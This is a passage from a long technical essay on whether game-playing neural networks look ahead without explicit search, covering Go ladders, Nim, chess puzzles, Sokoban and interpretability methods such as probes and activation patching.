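| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The "value network alone" looks one move ahead, because it tries each legal move and picks the one that leads to the worst-rated position for the opponent. Searching with 400 simulations makes AlphaZero 693 Elo points stronger than its policy network, and Leela Chess Zero 566 points stronger. By the Elo formula, the searching versions would score about 98 and 96 percent against their own policy networks.

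Better networks also improve programs that search, since the search uses the network. When Monroe and colleagues put their new network into the full Leela program, it played more than 100 points stronger than with an older network of similar size. Without search, the same change added 278 points. The gain may be smaller with search because the search was already correcting some of the older network's mistakes, although points from separate tournaments are not strictly comparable.

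In the replies to Yamashita's post, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, gave an example of an error that search did not correct. White could win at once with a particular move, but Leela's policy network gave 94.46 percent of its probability to another, and the winning move was among those that shared the last 0.03 percent. After White played the move the network rated highest, Black could win by half a point by playing where White should have played. Leela, playing Black, searched and then resigned. Pascutto wrote that he regularly saw winning moves with a prior below 0.1 percent, which his program in practice never searched.

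In the same discussion, David Wu, who later created KataGo, described an error in Leela's value network. Black was winning by about five points if a large white group was dead, yet the network gave White a 90 percent chance of winning. Wu suspected that it was averaging two different outcomes. Suppose the group has a 20 percent chance of living, and that White wins by 80 points if it lives and loses by 5 if it dies. White's average margin is then 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 5 = 12 points, but White wins only one game in five. A search can settle whether the group lives by playing on until it is clearly alive or captured. These examples are from 2017, and later networks are much stronger.

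### Networks written by hand

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, dated November 2026, Garrido Merchán had a language model write every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules, without training them on any games. Playing without search on the standard boards, the Connect Four network won over 99 percent of its games against random play, and the Othello network won about 87 percent. The two networks lost all 1,600 games against searches that looked four moves ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello.

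On a smaller Connect Four board, the handwritten rules chose correctly in all but 751 of 104,399 positions. An exhaustive search found the right moves for those exceptions, and the language model stored them in the network as a table. The network then played perfectly on that board. The standard board has too many positions to find and store the exceptions.

In chess endgames, a network can find most mates in one and still win few games. With a king and rook against a lone king, the network found 84.9 percent of the available mates in one, but its move brought mate closer in only 7.0 percent of all positions. It won 0.57 percent of full games and gave the rook away in more than half of them. With a queen instead of a rook, it found every mate in one and won 9.1 percent of games. The other games with the queen reached the move limit, usually with the queen still on the board. Any move that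 keeps a won position won is optimal, so without a move limit a player could make only optimal moves in these endgames and still never win. Go under superko avoids this problem because every game has to end.

Garrido Merchán attributes the defeats to the design of the networks, which compute a move in one pass without search. The comparison with search supports this for networks with handwritten rules, but it does not show that a single pass can't produce good play. The study also describes a network of the same general design that plays perfectly because it stores the right move for every endgame position, and Garrido Merchán accepts that the limit lies in deriving a compact network, not in what such a network could represent. Trained chess networks plan far better in one pass, as the 58 percent success rate on mates in five shows. The 1,600 losses are evidence about what a language model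 can write into weights by reasoning from the rules, but they provide little evidence about what training can achieve.

### A short rule that is hard to learn

One of the networks in that study plays Nim perfectly. In Nim, the players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Charles Bouton published the winning rule in 1901. To apply it, a player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

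Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left and right columns each have two 1s, but the middle column has only one. Taking two stones from the pile of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column has an even number of 1s. Any move the opponent makes will then leave at least one column odd.

The handwritten network plays Nim with three piles of up to seven stones. It has 4,323 weights and needs no table of exceptions. Garrido Merchán checked its rule in all 512 positions, and it never loses from any of the 448 where the player to move can win. A compact network for Nim therefore exists, but a language model wrote its weights, so this is not evidence that training would find them.

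In *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2022, Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim through self-play. The programs coped with small versions of the game, but their learning deteriorated badly as the number of piles grew. The revised version of the paper keeps this finding and attributes the difficulty to parity, or whether a count is odd or even.

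Parity is hard to learn because knowing only part of the input doesn't help. Suppose a network sees two of three piles, and the third can have any size from zero to seven. For any first two piles, exactly one of the eight possible sizes makes the position lost, so seeing two piles doesn't help the network judge who is winning. A network that has learned to account for all the piles but one therefore does no better than it did before training. Training improves a network in small steps that each have to reduce its errors, but accounting for more piles doesn't reduce them until every pile is included.

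Nim has a compact rule for optimal play, but training often fails to find it. Go is mostly easier to learn, because a network that judges most groups correctly already wins more games than one that judges few. Some parts of Go resemble Nim, though. In a race to capture, one extra liberty can reverse the result, so a network that miscounts slightly may choose the wrong move.

A short rule may also need a large network. Wythoff's game is a variant of Nim in which players may also take the same number of stones from both piles. A formula based on the golden ratio gives the lost positions, but the handwritten network still needed a stored entry for 57 of 64 positions because its basic operations could not express the formula exactly for piles of every size.

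### A human against KataGo with two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with two handicap stones, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported. KataGo was using search, and its network alone would presumably have done worse.

International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin lost the first game after an error in a corner, although his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99 percent. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could examine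 some 26,000 variations in that time.

Estimates of Shin's head start range from about 17 to 18.5 points. If 18.5 is the margin by which Black would win with perfect play, then

final margin = 18.5 − points lost through Shin's mistakes + points lost through KataGo's mistakes.

Shin therefore lost 14 more points through mistakes than KataGo did in the second game, and 7 more in the third. We know only the difference, so in the second game Shin might have lost 14 points and KataGo none, or Shin 40 and KataGo 26. This means we can't tell from the match how far KataGo is from perfect play, and the starting figure is itself a program's estimate.

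Even a perfect player could have lost these games, since White almost certainly starts a two-stone game in a lost position. Shin said after the match that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. A human professional giving a handicap would look for complications that the opponent might misjudge.

The match makes the gap between the best human and KataGo look smaller than some analysts had thought. According to The Korea Times, some had suggested before the match that a human might need six stones. But the match was only three games, and a player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 22 percent of the time. Shin said that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he had said before the match that beating it in an even game was currently impossible.

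## What it means to represent lookahead

A network that plays without search doesn't try out continuations on a board, but it may still compute some of them in its layers. Whether it "looks ahead" depends partly on the definition, and researchers use the phrase in four ways.

### Four kinds of lookahead

Search outside the network sets up positions that could arise later, evaluates them, and chooses the present move based on those evaluations. The Monte Carlo Go programs from before AlphaGo chose moves by the results of random games. They had no neural network, so this was the only kind of lookahead they could do.

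In internal lookahead along one line of play, the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute between input and output) represent specific future moves, and the network uses those representations to choose the present move. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives an example outside games, in which language models completed rhyming couplets. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, held information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before writing any of the second line, and changing that information changed the rhyme. The model ran no search program and did not learn to rhyme from one. Ma and Rui did not test whether it compared several rhyme words, so their results show lookahead along only one continuation.

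A network that searches internally represents more than one continuation, estimates where each leads, and chooses between them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The program learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, with no search to imitate. When Bush and colleagues decoded its activations, they saw a direct route for a box appear and then be replaced by a longer one because the direct route would not have worked.

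Amortised search, the principle behind AlphaGo Zero's training, is search done beforehand and reused. The simplest case is a table of chess endgames that a computer has filled in by exhaustive search. A program that plays from the table only has to look up the position.

Amortised search describes where a player's knowledge came from, while the other three describe what happens when it chooses a move, so a network can have both amortised search and internal lookahead. The chess program Leela Chess Zero may be an example. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of Leela's network that had learned from the search results of an earlier model. We can't tell from the network's training history whether it imitates the search with rules of thumb that usually give the same answer or carries out a small search of its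 own.

The distinction between the network and the search around it is also not always sharp. Wang and colleagues note that a hard-coded module outside KataGo's network supplies the ladder information among its inputs. The network therefore receives the results of a little explicit lookahead even at a single visit.

Researchers also differ over how strictly to define internal lookahead. Bush and colleagues count a program as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Jenner told Filan in episode *38.3* of the podcast AXRP that he used a looser standard, which requires the network to represent moves it is likely to make later and use them to decide what to do now. At least two procedures meet that standard. A network might start from a possible checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible move in turn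 and look for a good follow-up. Jenner said that his experiments did not distinguish between them.

### Hard cases

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, since all the intelligence would be the programmers'. The list would be far too long for anyone to build the machine, but that didn't affect Block's argument against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers. He concluded that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its answers.

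A complete table of best Go moves is a machine of the same type. Somebody would have had to search to fill it, so it has amortised search, but it doesn't look ahead during a game. The table contains the player's future moves in other rows, but the program doesn't read those rows until the game reaches them. Suppose someone replaces the entry for a later position with a blunder. A player who was counting on the old move there, and who learned of the change, might now choose a different line. The program with the table would still play the same move as before. Internal lookahead therefore requires that future moves affect the present choice, not only that they are stored.

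Real networks also play well in positions that were not in their training data, so they are not such tables. Ruoss and colleagues took their chess network's success in new positions as a sign that it had learned an approximate version of the engine's search-based evaluation. But ruling out memorization doesn't establish that, because a large collection of rules of thumb would also work in new positions.

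A closed rule needs even less than a table. In the take-away game, a player can play perfectly by always leaving a multiple of three, which takes one division per move. A person can discover this rule by proof, without any search. A player who uses a rule found that way has none of the four kinds of lookahead.

A network that recognizes a certain corner shape as dead is a more difficult case. Its activations carry information about the future, since "dead" means that the opponent can capture the group, but they need not contain the capturing moves. It makes sense to require that lookahead include the moves themselves, because otherwise every value network would look ahead just by predicting who will win. The network may even kill the group without lookahead. If the owner resists, the shape changes slightly each turn, and the network can recognize the right answer to each new shape. It would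 then play the whole killing sequence correctly without representing two of its moves at once.

Strong human players often see a move at once and then check it by reading out the continuation. Seeing the move resembles amortised search, because it draws on years of earlier reading, and checking it is search. The check helped to choose the move if the player would have looked for another one had it failed, even if it only confirmed their first impression. Reading done after the stone is on the board is not part of the decision.

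### What behaviour can show

Good moves are weak evidence of lookahead, since a lookup table or a closed-form rule could produce them. Even a program that plays better when it has more time may not be planning. Researchers had known since 2019 that Sokoban programs of the type Bush and colleagues studied solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move. Bush and colleagues still considered it an open question whether these programs plan, because something other than planning might explain the improvement.

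A network's mistakes don't settle whether it looks ahead either. A network that regularly fails when the winning line is long probably doesn't read such lines reliably. But it may also represent the right continuation and play something else, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned preferences can override lookahead. Researchers have to examine the activations to tell these cases apart.

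### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. The network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies the activations **h** by a list of weights **w** for each possible answer *k* and picks the answer with the highest score:

score of *k* = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ.

The possible outputs of a probe for a future move might be the squares of a chessboard. Researchers run the network on many positions where they know how play continued, train the probe on the activations from some of them, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the right square far more often than chance, the activations contain information about the future move.

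The network may still not use that move. The simplest reason is that the present position often determines what comes next. Suppose Black can attack a white group and White has only one good reply. Any network that encodes the group's shape also indirectly encodes where White will play. A probe can learn the connection between shape and reply from its own training examples, even if the network never made that connection.

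Researchers therefore compare the probe with others that have the same opportunity to learn but no access to the trained network's computations. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Bush and colleagues gave a probe the raw board. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which examines an image model that draws chess moves, includes a stricter comparison with a probe that receives a description of the board and the true first move. The tests also leave out squares that earlier moves in the line used. Otherwise a probe could "predict" that the opponent will recapture just by finding the square where the first move landed.

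These comparisons can show that the network has computed something about the future, but not that it uses the result. In Ma and Rui's couplets, a probe could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next position in the largest model of each of three families. To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63 percent of Gemma-3-27B's completions then switched to the other rhyme, but almost none of Qwen3-32B's or Llama-3.1-70B's did. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break may have been only a by-product of reading that word. The 63 percent comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates between 40 and 90 percent, but the contrast with the other models is large.

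A probe can also miss information that is there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. Linear probes could recover the board state from its activations when they classified each piece as "mine" or "yours", but not when they classified it as black or white. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

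### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations as it runs and observe the effect on its output. The replacement Ma and Rui made is called activation patching. In chess, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. If the right move becomes much less likely, those activations contained something the network needed. To focus on lookahead, they chose alterations that had a large effect on the network's preferred move but little effect on a weaker network's. They assumed that such changes would mostly not affect moves chosen by simple rules of thumb.

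Patching shows that the information in some part of the network matters, but not what it is about. A square where a piece will land in two moves may also matter in the current position, perhaps because it is badly defended. Jenner told Filan that his probe and his interventions were complementary, because the probe was clearly about future moves but showed only a correlation, while the interventions showed causes but needed an argument to connect them with future moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, could decode the opponent's moves from the same network but found no conclusive sign that it used them. Cruz notes that patching may overlook effects spread over several parts of a network.

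The most convincing experiments edit the decoded content. When researchers changed a piece on the board they had decoded from Othello-GPT, it predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. The edited representation was of the current board rather than a future one, but the same method can test lookahead.

Bush and colleagues used it in Sokoban levels where the program could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. Their probe had learned one vector for "the player will never step here" and one for each direction of movement. They added the "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short path and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the program's three layers, it solved the level by the long path in 98.8 percent of trials, compared with 27.8 percent for random vectors of similar size. In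 other levels they tried to make it push a box the long way round, and succeeded in 80.6 percent of trials, compared with 4.1 percent for random vectors.

The program's response to the edits is good evidence that it was acting on a plan. The edits did not force every step, because the direction vector applied only to the first square of the long path and the program followed the rest of the path without one. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long path.

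Making a network play worse is much weaker evidence than making it play a particular different move, since almost any damage can make it worse. Jenner said that removing his probe's direction from the chess network's activations often harmed its play, but so did other changes to the activations. He had no results in which adding a vector from the probe made the network play a chosen alternative move.

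Showing that a network compares several lines requires a further test. In the interview, Filan suggested a position with two ways to force checkmate, one with a knight and one with a rook. If the network chooses the knight, researchers could suppress its representation of the later knight move and see whether it switches to the rook, since a network that follows only one line would have no alternative to switch to.

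### Why depth limits a single pass

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a network with 80 layers can carry out at most about 80 sequential steps, however many calculations it does in parallel at each step. If it used one layer per move, it could not follow a 100-move continuation to the end.

It may be able to skip steps, though. Suppose every move in a line is forced, and each point on the board has an arrow to the point where the next stone must go. The first layer records where each point's arrow leads. The second layer reads the record at that destination to get the point two steps away. The third layer reaches four steps and the eighth reaches 128. This works only if information can pass between distant points. A layer with 3×3 filters passes information just one point in each direction, so crossing a 19×19 board takes 18 such layers. KataGo's network avoids this limit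 by also pooling information from the whole board.

In most fights the moves are not forced, so the continuations branch. With 250 legal moves per turn, there are about 3.9 billion lines of four moves. A layer that holds 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points has only 92,416 numbers. A network that searches internally must therefore skip nearly all continuations, as an ordinary search does.

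Ruoss and colleagues compared chess networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7 percent with two layers, 40.5 with four, 79.5 with eight, 81.3 with sixteen and 79.5 with thirty-two. This fits the idea that networks need a certain number of sequential steps, but it doesn't show that they use those steps to look ahead. Accuracy may level off after eight layers because further steps are of little use in chess, or because training fails to make use of them. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled out a benefit from depth.

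Some networks avoid the limit by repeating their layers. The Sokoban program runs through its layers three times per step. When Bush and colleagues gave it 15 extra rounds by making it wait for five steps, the plans they decoded became better predictors of its later actions. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), letting a network take extra internal steps before committing to an answer raised its accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku from 15 to 35 percent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network that repeats its layers but still failed on a 40×40 level because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares.

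A Go network without search starts over on every turn, and only the moves on the board can carry a plan from one turn to the next. Ruoss and colleagues found that their chess network, when it had several winning moves, could begin one mating plan and switch to another on the next turn, and it sometimes failed to win a won game as a result. They had to use Stockfish to choose among the winning moves.

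### Jang's puzzle

Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview from May 2026, he said he had always found it "very mysterious" that a network of only ten layers could amortise such a deep search. A game can last 300 moves, and ten layers allow only ten steps in sequence. Later in the interview, he pointed out that a network can do a great deal in parallel at each step. Ten layers is also small for a Go network, though Jang said that a network with under three million weights would already beat most human players.

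A network can play well without searching partly because it only has to learn to predict the results of a search. The evaluations that Ruoss and colleagues used for training would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days to compute, but the network didn't have to repeat that work. It also needs much less information than the search produces. Jang compared this with weather forecasting, where people want to know where a hurricane will go, not the wind speed at every point. In Go, one extra stone can make the board unrecognizable 100 moves later without changing who is winning.

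Jang wondered whether this success means that our understanding of computational hardness is incomplete, while stressing that it proves nothing about whether P equals NP. The success doesn't contradict hardness theorems, because they concern exact answers in the worst case, and the network gives approximate answers in positions like those it trained on. But sometimes one extra stone does change the winner, as in a close race to capture. The network must then compute the details that a forecast leaves out, using only a fixed number of layers.

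## How Go networks judge ladders

In a ladder, one player puts a group in atari again and again while the other keeps extending it by one stone. Beginners learn to read ladders move by move. A ladder is a good test of whether a Go network looks ahead, because the chase can last more than 60 moves, nearly every move is forced, and a single stone on the far side of the board can reverse the result. But a network could use a shortcut to judge most ladders correctly without representing any of the moves.

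### A ladder on the board

The diagram shows the lower left corner of a board. X marks black stones already there, and O marks a white stone. The numbers give the order of play, and Black plays the odd numbers.

```
. . . . 9 . .
. . . 5 8 . .
. . 1 4 6 7 .
. X O 2 3 . .
. . X X . . .
. . . . . . .
```

Black 1 puts the white stone in atari. White extends to 2, which gives the group two liberties, and Black 3 takes one of them. White extends to 4 and has two liberties again, and Black 5 takes one. Black has to choose the correct side each time. If Black played move 3 at the point marked 4, White would extend to the point marked 3, have three liberties and get away.

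Every four moves, the same situation repeats one point further up and to the right. If the rest of a 19×19 board is empty, the chase runs to the opposite corner, where White has no room left and Black captures 32 stones on move 63.

The ladder fails if White already has a stone at column 14, row 14, counting from the lower left corner, before the chase begins. The first 41 moves are the same, but White's next move, at column 14, row 13, connects the fleeing group to that stone. The group then has three liberties, so Black can't put it in atari. Black is left with two broken lines of weak stones, and White can often put two of them in atari with one move. Black should never have started this ladder, because of a stone 11 columns and 11 rows away from the one under attack.

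Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker. It can stand on White's escape path or near it. In this ladder, a white stone on any of six neighbouring diagonals ahead of the chase usually lets White escape, because it either joins the fleeing group or leaves one of Black's chasing stones short of liberties.

### Playing out the chase or scanning the path

One way to judge a ladder is to simulate it, placing each stone in turn until White escapes or runs out of room. Another is to look along those six diagonals for a white stone. If there is one, Black shouldn't start the ladder, and if there isn't, Black can. (A slightly better version also checks whether a black stone stands in White's way first.)

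The scan works in ordinary ladders because the moves repeat, so the outcome can change only if the chase runs into something already on the board. Similarly, dividing by three gives the right move in the take-away game without considering later turns. A network that scans needs to represent facts about the present position, namely a white stone on a diagonal and a group in atari. It could learn to connect them from training games in which a search had played ladders out, and would then have amortised the search without using internal lookahead.

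Scanning also takes fewer layers than simulating the chase move by move. Each convolution, a layer with 3×3 filters, passes information one point in every direction, including diagonally, so information about the breaker at column 14, row 14 needs 11 convolutions to reach the white stone in the diagram. The chase takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so a network that simulated one move per convolution would need 42 convolutions to reach the breaker.

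The scan fails if the apparent breaker is weak. If the white stone at column 14 and row 14 has one black stone directly to its right and another directly above it, the scan still finds a white stone on the path and rejects the ladder. But when White connects to that stone on move 42, the combined group has only one liberty, and Black captures the whole group. Simulation gives the right answer because it counts the liberties when the groups connect.

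A better scan could check for black stones behind the breaker. The result may then depend on whether White can capture those stones, and a rule that handles this will have its own exceptions. There is almost certainly no fast rule that covers every ladder on boards of every size, because the general problem is PSPACE-complete. Marcel Crasmaru and John Tromp proved this with specially built positions where the players can choose which way the chase turns. An ordinary ladder has no such choices, and a program can follow it to the end in a number of steps proportional to the width of the board.

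### Ladder errors in ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero

Ladders were a persistent weakness of programs that learned by self-play. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested their program on decisive positions from 100 games with ladders, showing it each position in eight rotations and reflections. The mistake rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed constant, rose after each reduction, and then fell again. Searching 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

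Tian and colleagues concluded that the program never fully mastered ladders. They suspected that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorize specific situations instead. The weakness also appeared in an early version's games against professionals. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, and ladders were one cause, but the professionals could not keep their advantage.

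Go players found a more complicated pattern in Leela Zero, whose networks get no ladder information as input. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, written before the project stopped in 2021, xela tested seven of the networks on two positions. In the first, White can capture a black stone in a ladder, but in the second, black stones in the far corner break the ladder. The table shows the probability each network gave to starting the ladder, and whether the program chose a different move in the second position after a 2,000-visit search.

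| Network | Blocks | Ladder works | Ladder broken | Search avoided the broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | yes |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | yes |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | yes |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | no |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | no |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | no |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | yes |

Only the 40-block network's policy distinguished the two positions. Distance can explain why the smallest networks failed. The nearest breaker is 12 points from the move that starts the ladder, and a five-block network has only 11 convolutions (one at the input and two in each block), too few to cover that distance. But the 10-block network has 21, enough to cross the whole board, and still gave both ladders almost the same probability. A network with enough layers must still learn during training to scan the ladder's path.

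With search, the small networks found the right answer by reading the ladder out, while the 10-, 15- and 20-block networks spent over 90 percent of their visits on the losing move. The 10-block network's stronger policy made its search more selective. It gave Black's escape a low probability, so the search spent only 34 visits on it. Those visits followed the chase part of the way and stopped before reaching the breaker, and the network estimated White's chance of winning at 79 percent.

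The value network had a similar problem. In one case, the six-block network's search followed a working ladder almost to the edge of the board. Just before White's next move, the network gave Black a 69 percent chance of winning. Just after it, the network gave White a 100 percent chance, which shows that its evaluation of ladders did not reliably account for the next move.

These two positions can't show that the 40-block network had learned to read ladders, because they differed in all the other corners as well as in the breaker. A player called Uberdude pointed out in the same thread that the network might have learned only that a ladder running towards a black corner is good for Black. Moving the breaker one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder would test this. Uberdude also recalled that Leela Zero had tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat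 them as broken, so the two programs made opposite mistakes.

Dave Sigaty, another player in the thread, found a position where the later network 266 failed. White had started a working ladder, and instead of running, Black played a distant stone that broke it. White needed to deal with the threatened escape, but the program's top choice was a local reply to the distant stone. Of 1.3 million visits, only three had tried Black's escape. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, the program lowered its estimate of White's chances within 2,000 visits. The larger network may be able to judge many ladders in a single pass, but its policy overlooked this escape, and a very large search did not correct the mistake.

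### KataGo's ladder input

KataGo handled Sigaty's position after 252 visits, with a network of only 15 blocks. This is weak evidence about what networks learn, because a hard-coded module gives KataGo's network ladder results as input, including which moves would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network still has to learn when capturing is worthwhile, but it doesn't have to calculate whether the ladder works.

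Wang and colleagues say this module fixes a weakness that many programs shared, which was worst early in training but persisted even with thousands of visits per move. They add that such a fix works only for weaknesses that programmers know about and can handle with a separate routine. Because KataGo uses such a routine for ladders, it is the wrong program for studying what a network has learned about them, although it is the stronger program.

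How well a network judges ladders also depends on its design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to predict ladder results from two networks. The probes were right 59 percent of the time with a purely convolutional network and 80 percent with one that had added layers connecting distant points directly.

### What drives the judgement in Leela Zero

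*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) is the most detailed study of how a Go network judges ladders. Haoxing Du did the work during an internship at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and chose Leela Zero because it has no ladder inputs. The network has 40 blocks, which Du calls layers and numbers from 0 to 39. Each block outputs 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid of numbers, one for each point on the board.

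Information about a point mostly stays at that point as it passes through the network, and information in a channel mostly stays in that channel. Du checked this by feeding the output of intermediate layers directly into the part of the network that produces move probabilities. The best moves stood out by about layer 10, but the full set of probabilities did not closely match the final output until after layer 30. Because channels keep their roles, it makes sense to follow a single channel through several layers.

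Du generated pairs of boards that showed the beginning of a ladder and differed only in whether a breaker was present. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied between pairs. Black was the attacker and had to decide whether to continue. Over 50 pairs, the network's average log probability of continuing was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7 and 3.4 percent. The network therefore distinguished the two cases well on average. However, Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately.

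To find the parts responsible, Du used activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. The effect of a replacement was

(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker),

where each term is the log probability of continuing the ladder. An effect of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 100 percent means the network behaved as if the breaker were there.

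Replacing channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9 percent. Given the averages above, this would lower the probability of continuing from 39.7 to about 5.6 percent. The replacement changes only 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers. Replacing the next most important channel, 244, in the same layers had an effect of 15.7 percent. Channel 118 deals with ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found that each of the other three directions seems to have a similar channel. The network had to learn each direction separately because nothing in its design makes it treat a rotated board as the same position.

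Channel 118 seems to indicate a stone that would break a ladder if there were one, but it does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore recognize the ladder. The channel's behavior fits a scan rather than a simulation, because a simulation would have no chase to follow on a board without a ladder.

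The timing also suggests a scan rather than a move-by-move simulation. With two convolutions per layer, information travels at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the ladder move, and by layer 4 the channel already differed sharply between the two boards. A chase across the same distance would take about 30 moves. The early layers have about a dozen convolutions in total, too few to simulate it one move at a time.

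Du had hoped to find internal search but concluded that Leela Zero seems to read ladders with simple heuristics instead. A few channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but replacing their activations did not affect the network's judgement.

That conclusion is probably right for these boards, but the patching result supports it less directly than it may appear to. The two boards in each pair differ only in the breaker, so any channel that passes information about that stone to the rest of the network will have a large effect, whatever the later layers do with it. Channel 118 could be an early signal that a stone is in the way, and later layers could make the decision. Du found that layers before the tenth had essentially no direct effect on the output, so later layers must at least turn the signal into a move. The failure to find a working simulation in those later layers is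 some evidence against one, but patching can miss a computation spread over many channels.

It is also not fully clear how the network computes channel 118, which carries much of the information about the breaker. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel, in layers 0 to 3, that help to form it. Together they accounted for an effect of only 31.5 percent, compared with 79.9 percent from replacing the channel itself.

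Du's breakers were all single stones on the path, and for those, scanning and simulating give the same answer. The weak breaker described earlier would distinguish the two methods. If a network refused to start that ladder but started the same ladder without the white stone, it would be making the mistake a scan makes. If it started both ladders, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might have learned a more elaborate scan that checks the stones around the breaker.

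There appears to be no later study of lookahead inside a Go network. In May 2025, Cruz's list of earlier work on the internals of game-playing models included studies of Othello, chess and a block-stacking puzzle, but none of Go. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, from August 2025, cites Du for Go but only chess and Sokoban studies for lookahead and planning. The direct evidence from Go therefore comes from one network, Leela Zero, and one tactic, the ladder, which has an unusually good shortcut in scanning for ladder breakers. A race to capture or a fight over a group's eyes may have no such shortcut, so Leela Zero could use the shortcut for ladders and still represent future moves when it judges other fights.

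## Lookahead found inside chess networks

Researchers ran the most direct tests for internal lookahead on the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. If this kind of training can produce lookahead in a chess network, it could in principle do so in a Go network.

The chess network is also easier to examine than most Go networks. It is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which set how much information flows from one square to another for every ordered pair of squares. The network's final step scores a move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves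 and the square where it lands.

From this, the team reasoned that if the network stores the present move on the squares involved, it might store later moves on their squares too. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They call these the first, second and third moves, so the third move is White's own next move. A network that looks ahead should have some information about a rook on h4 before the knight moves.

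### Choosing the puzzles

Rules of thumb are enough for many chess positions, so Jenner and colleagues searched for positions where such rules fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and filtered them using a tiny network of 390,000 weights. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if the tiny network gave more than 10 percent probability to any move the solver has to find.

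The researchers also required the large network to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50 percent, because when it fails a puzzle, they don't know which line to look for inside it. Finally, the tiny network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, because an unpredictable reply makes the third move unpredictable too. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, passed.

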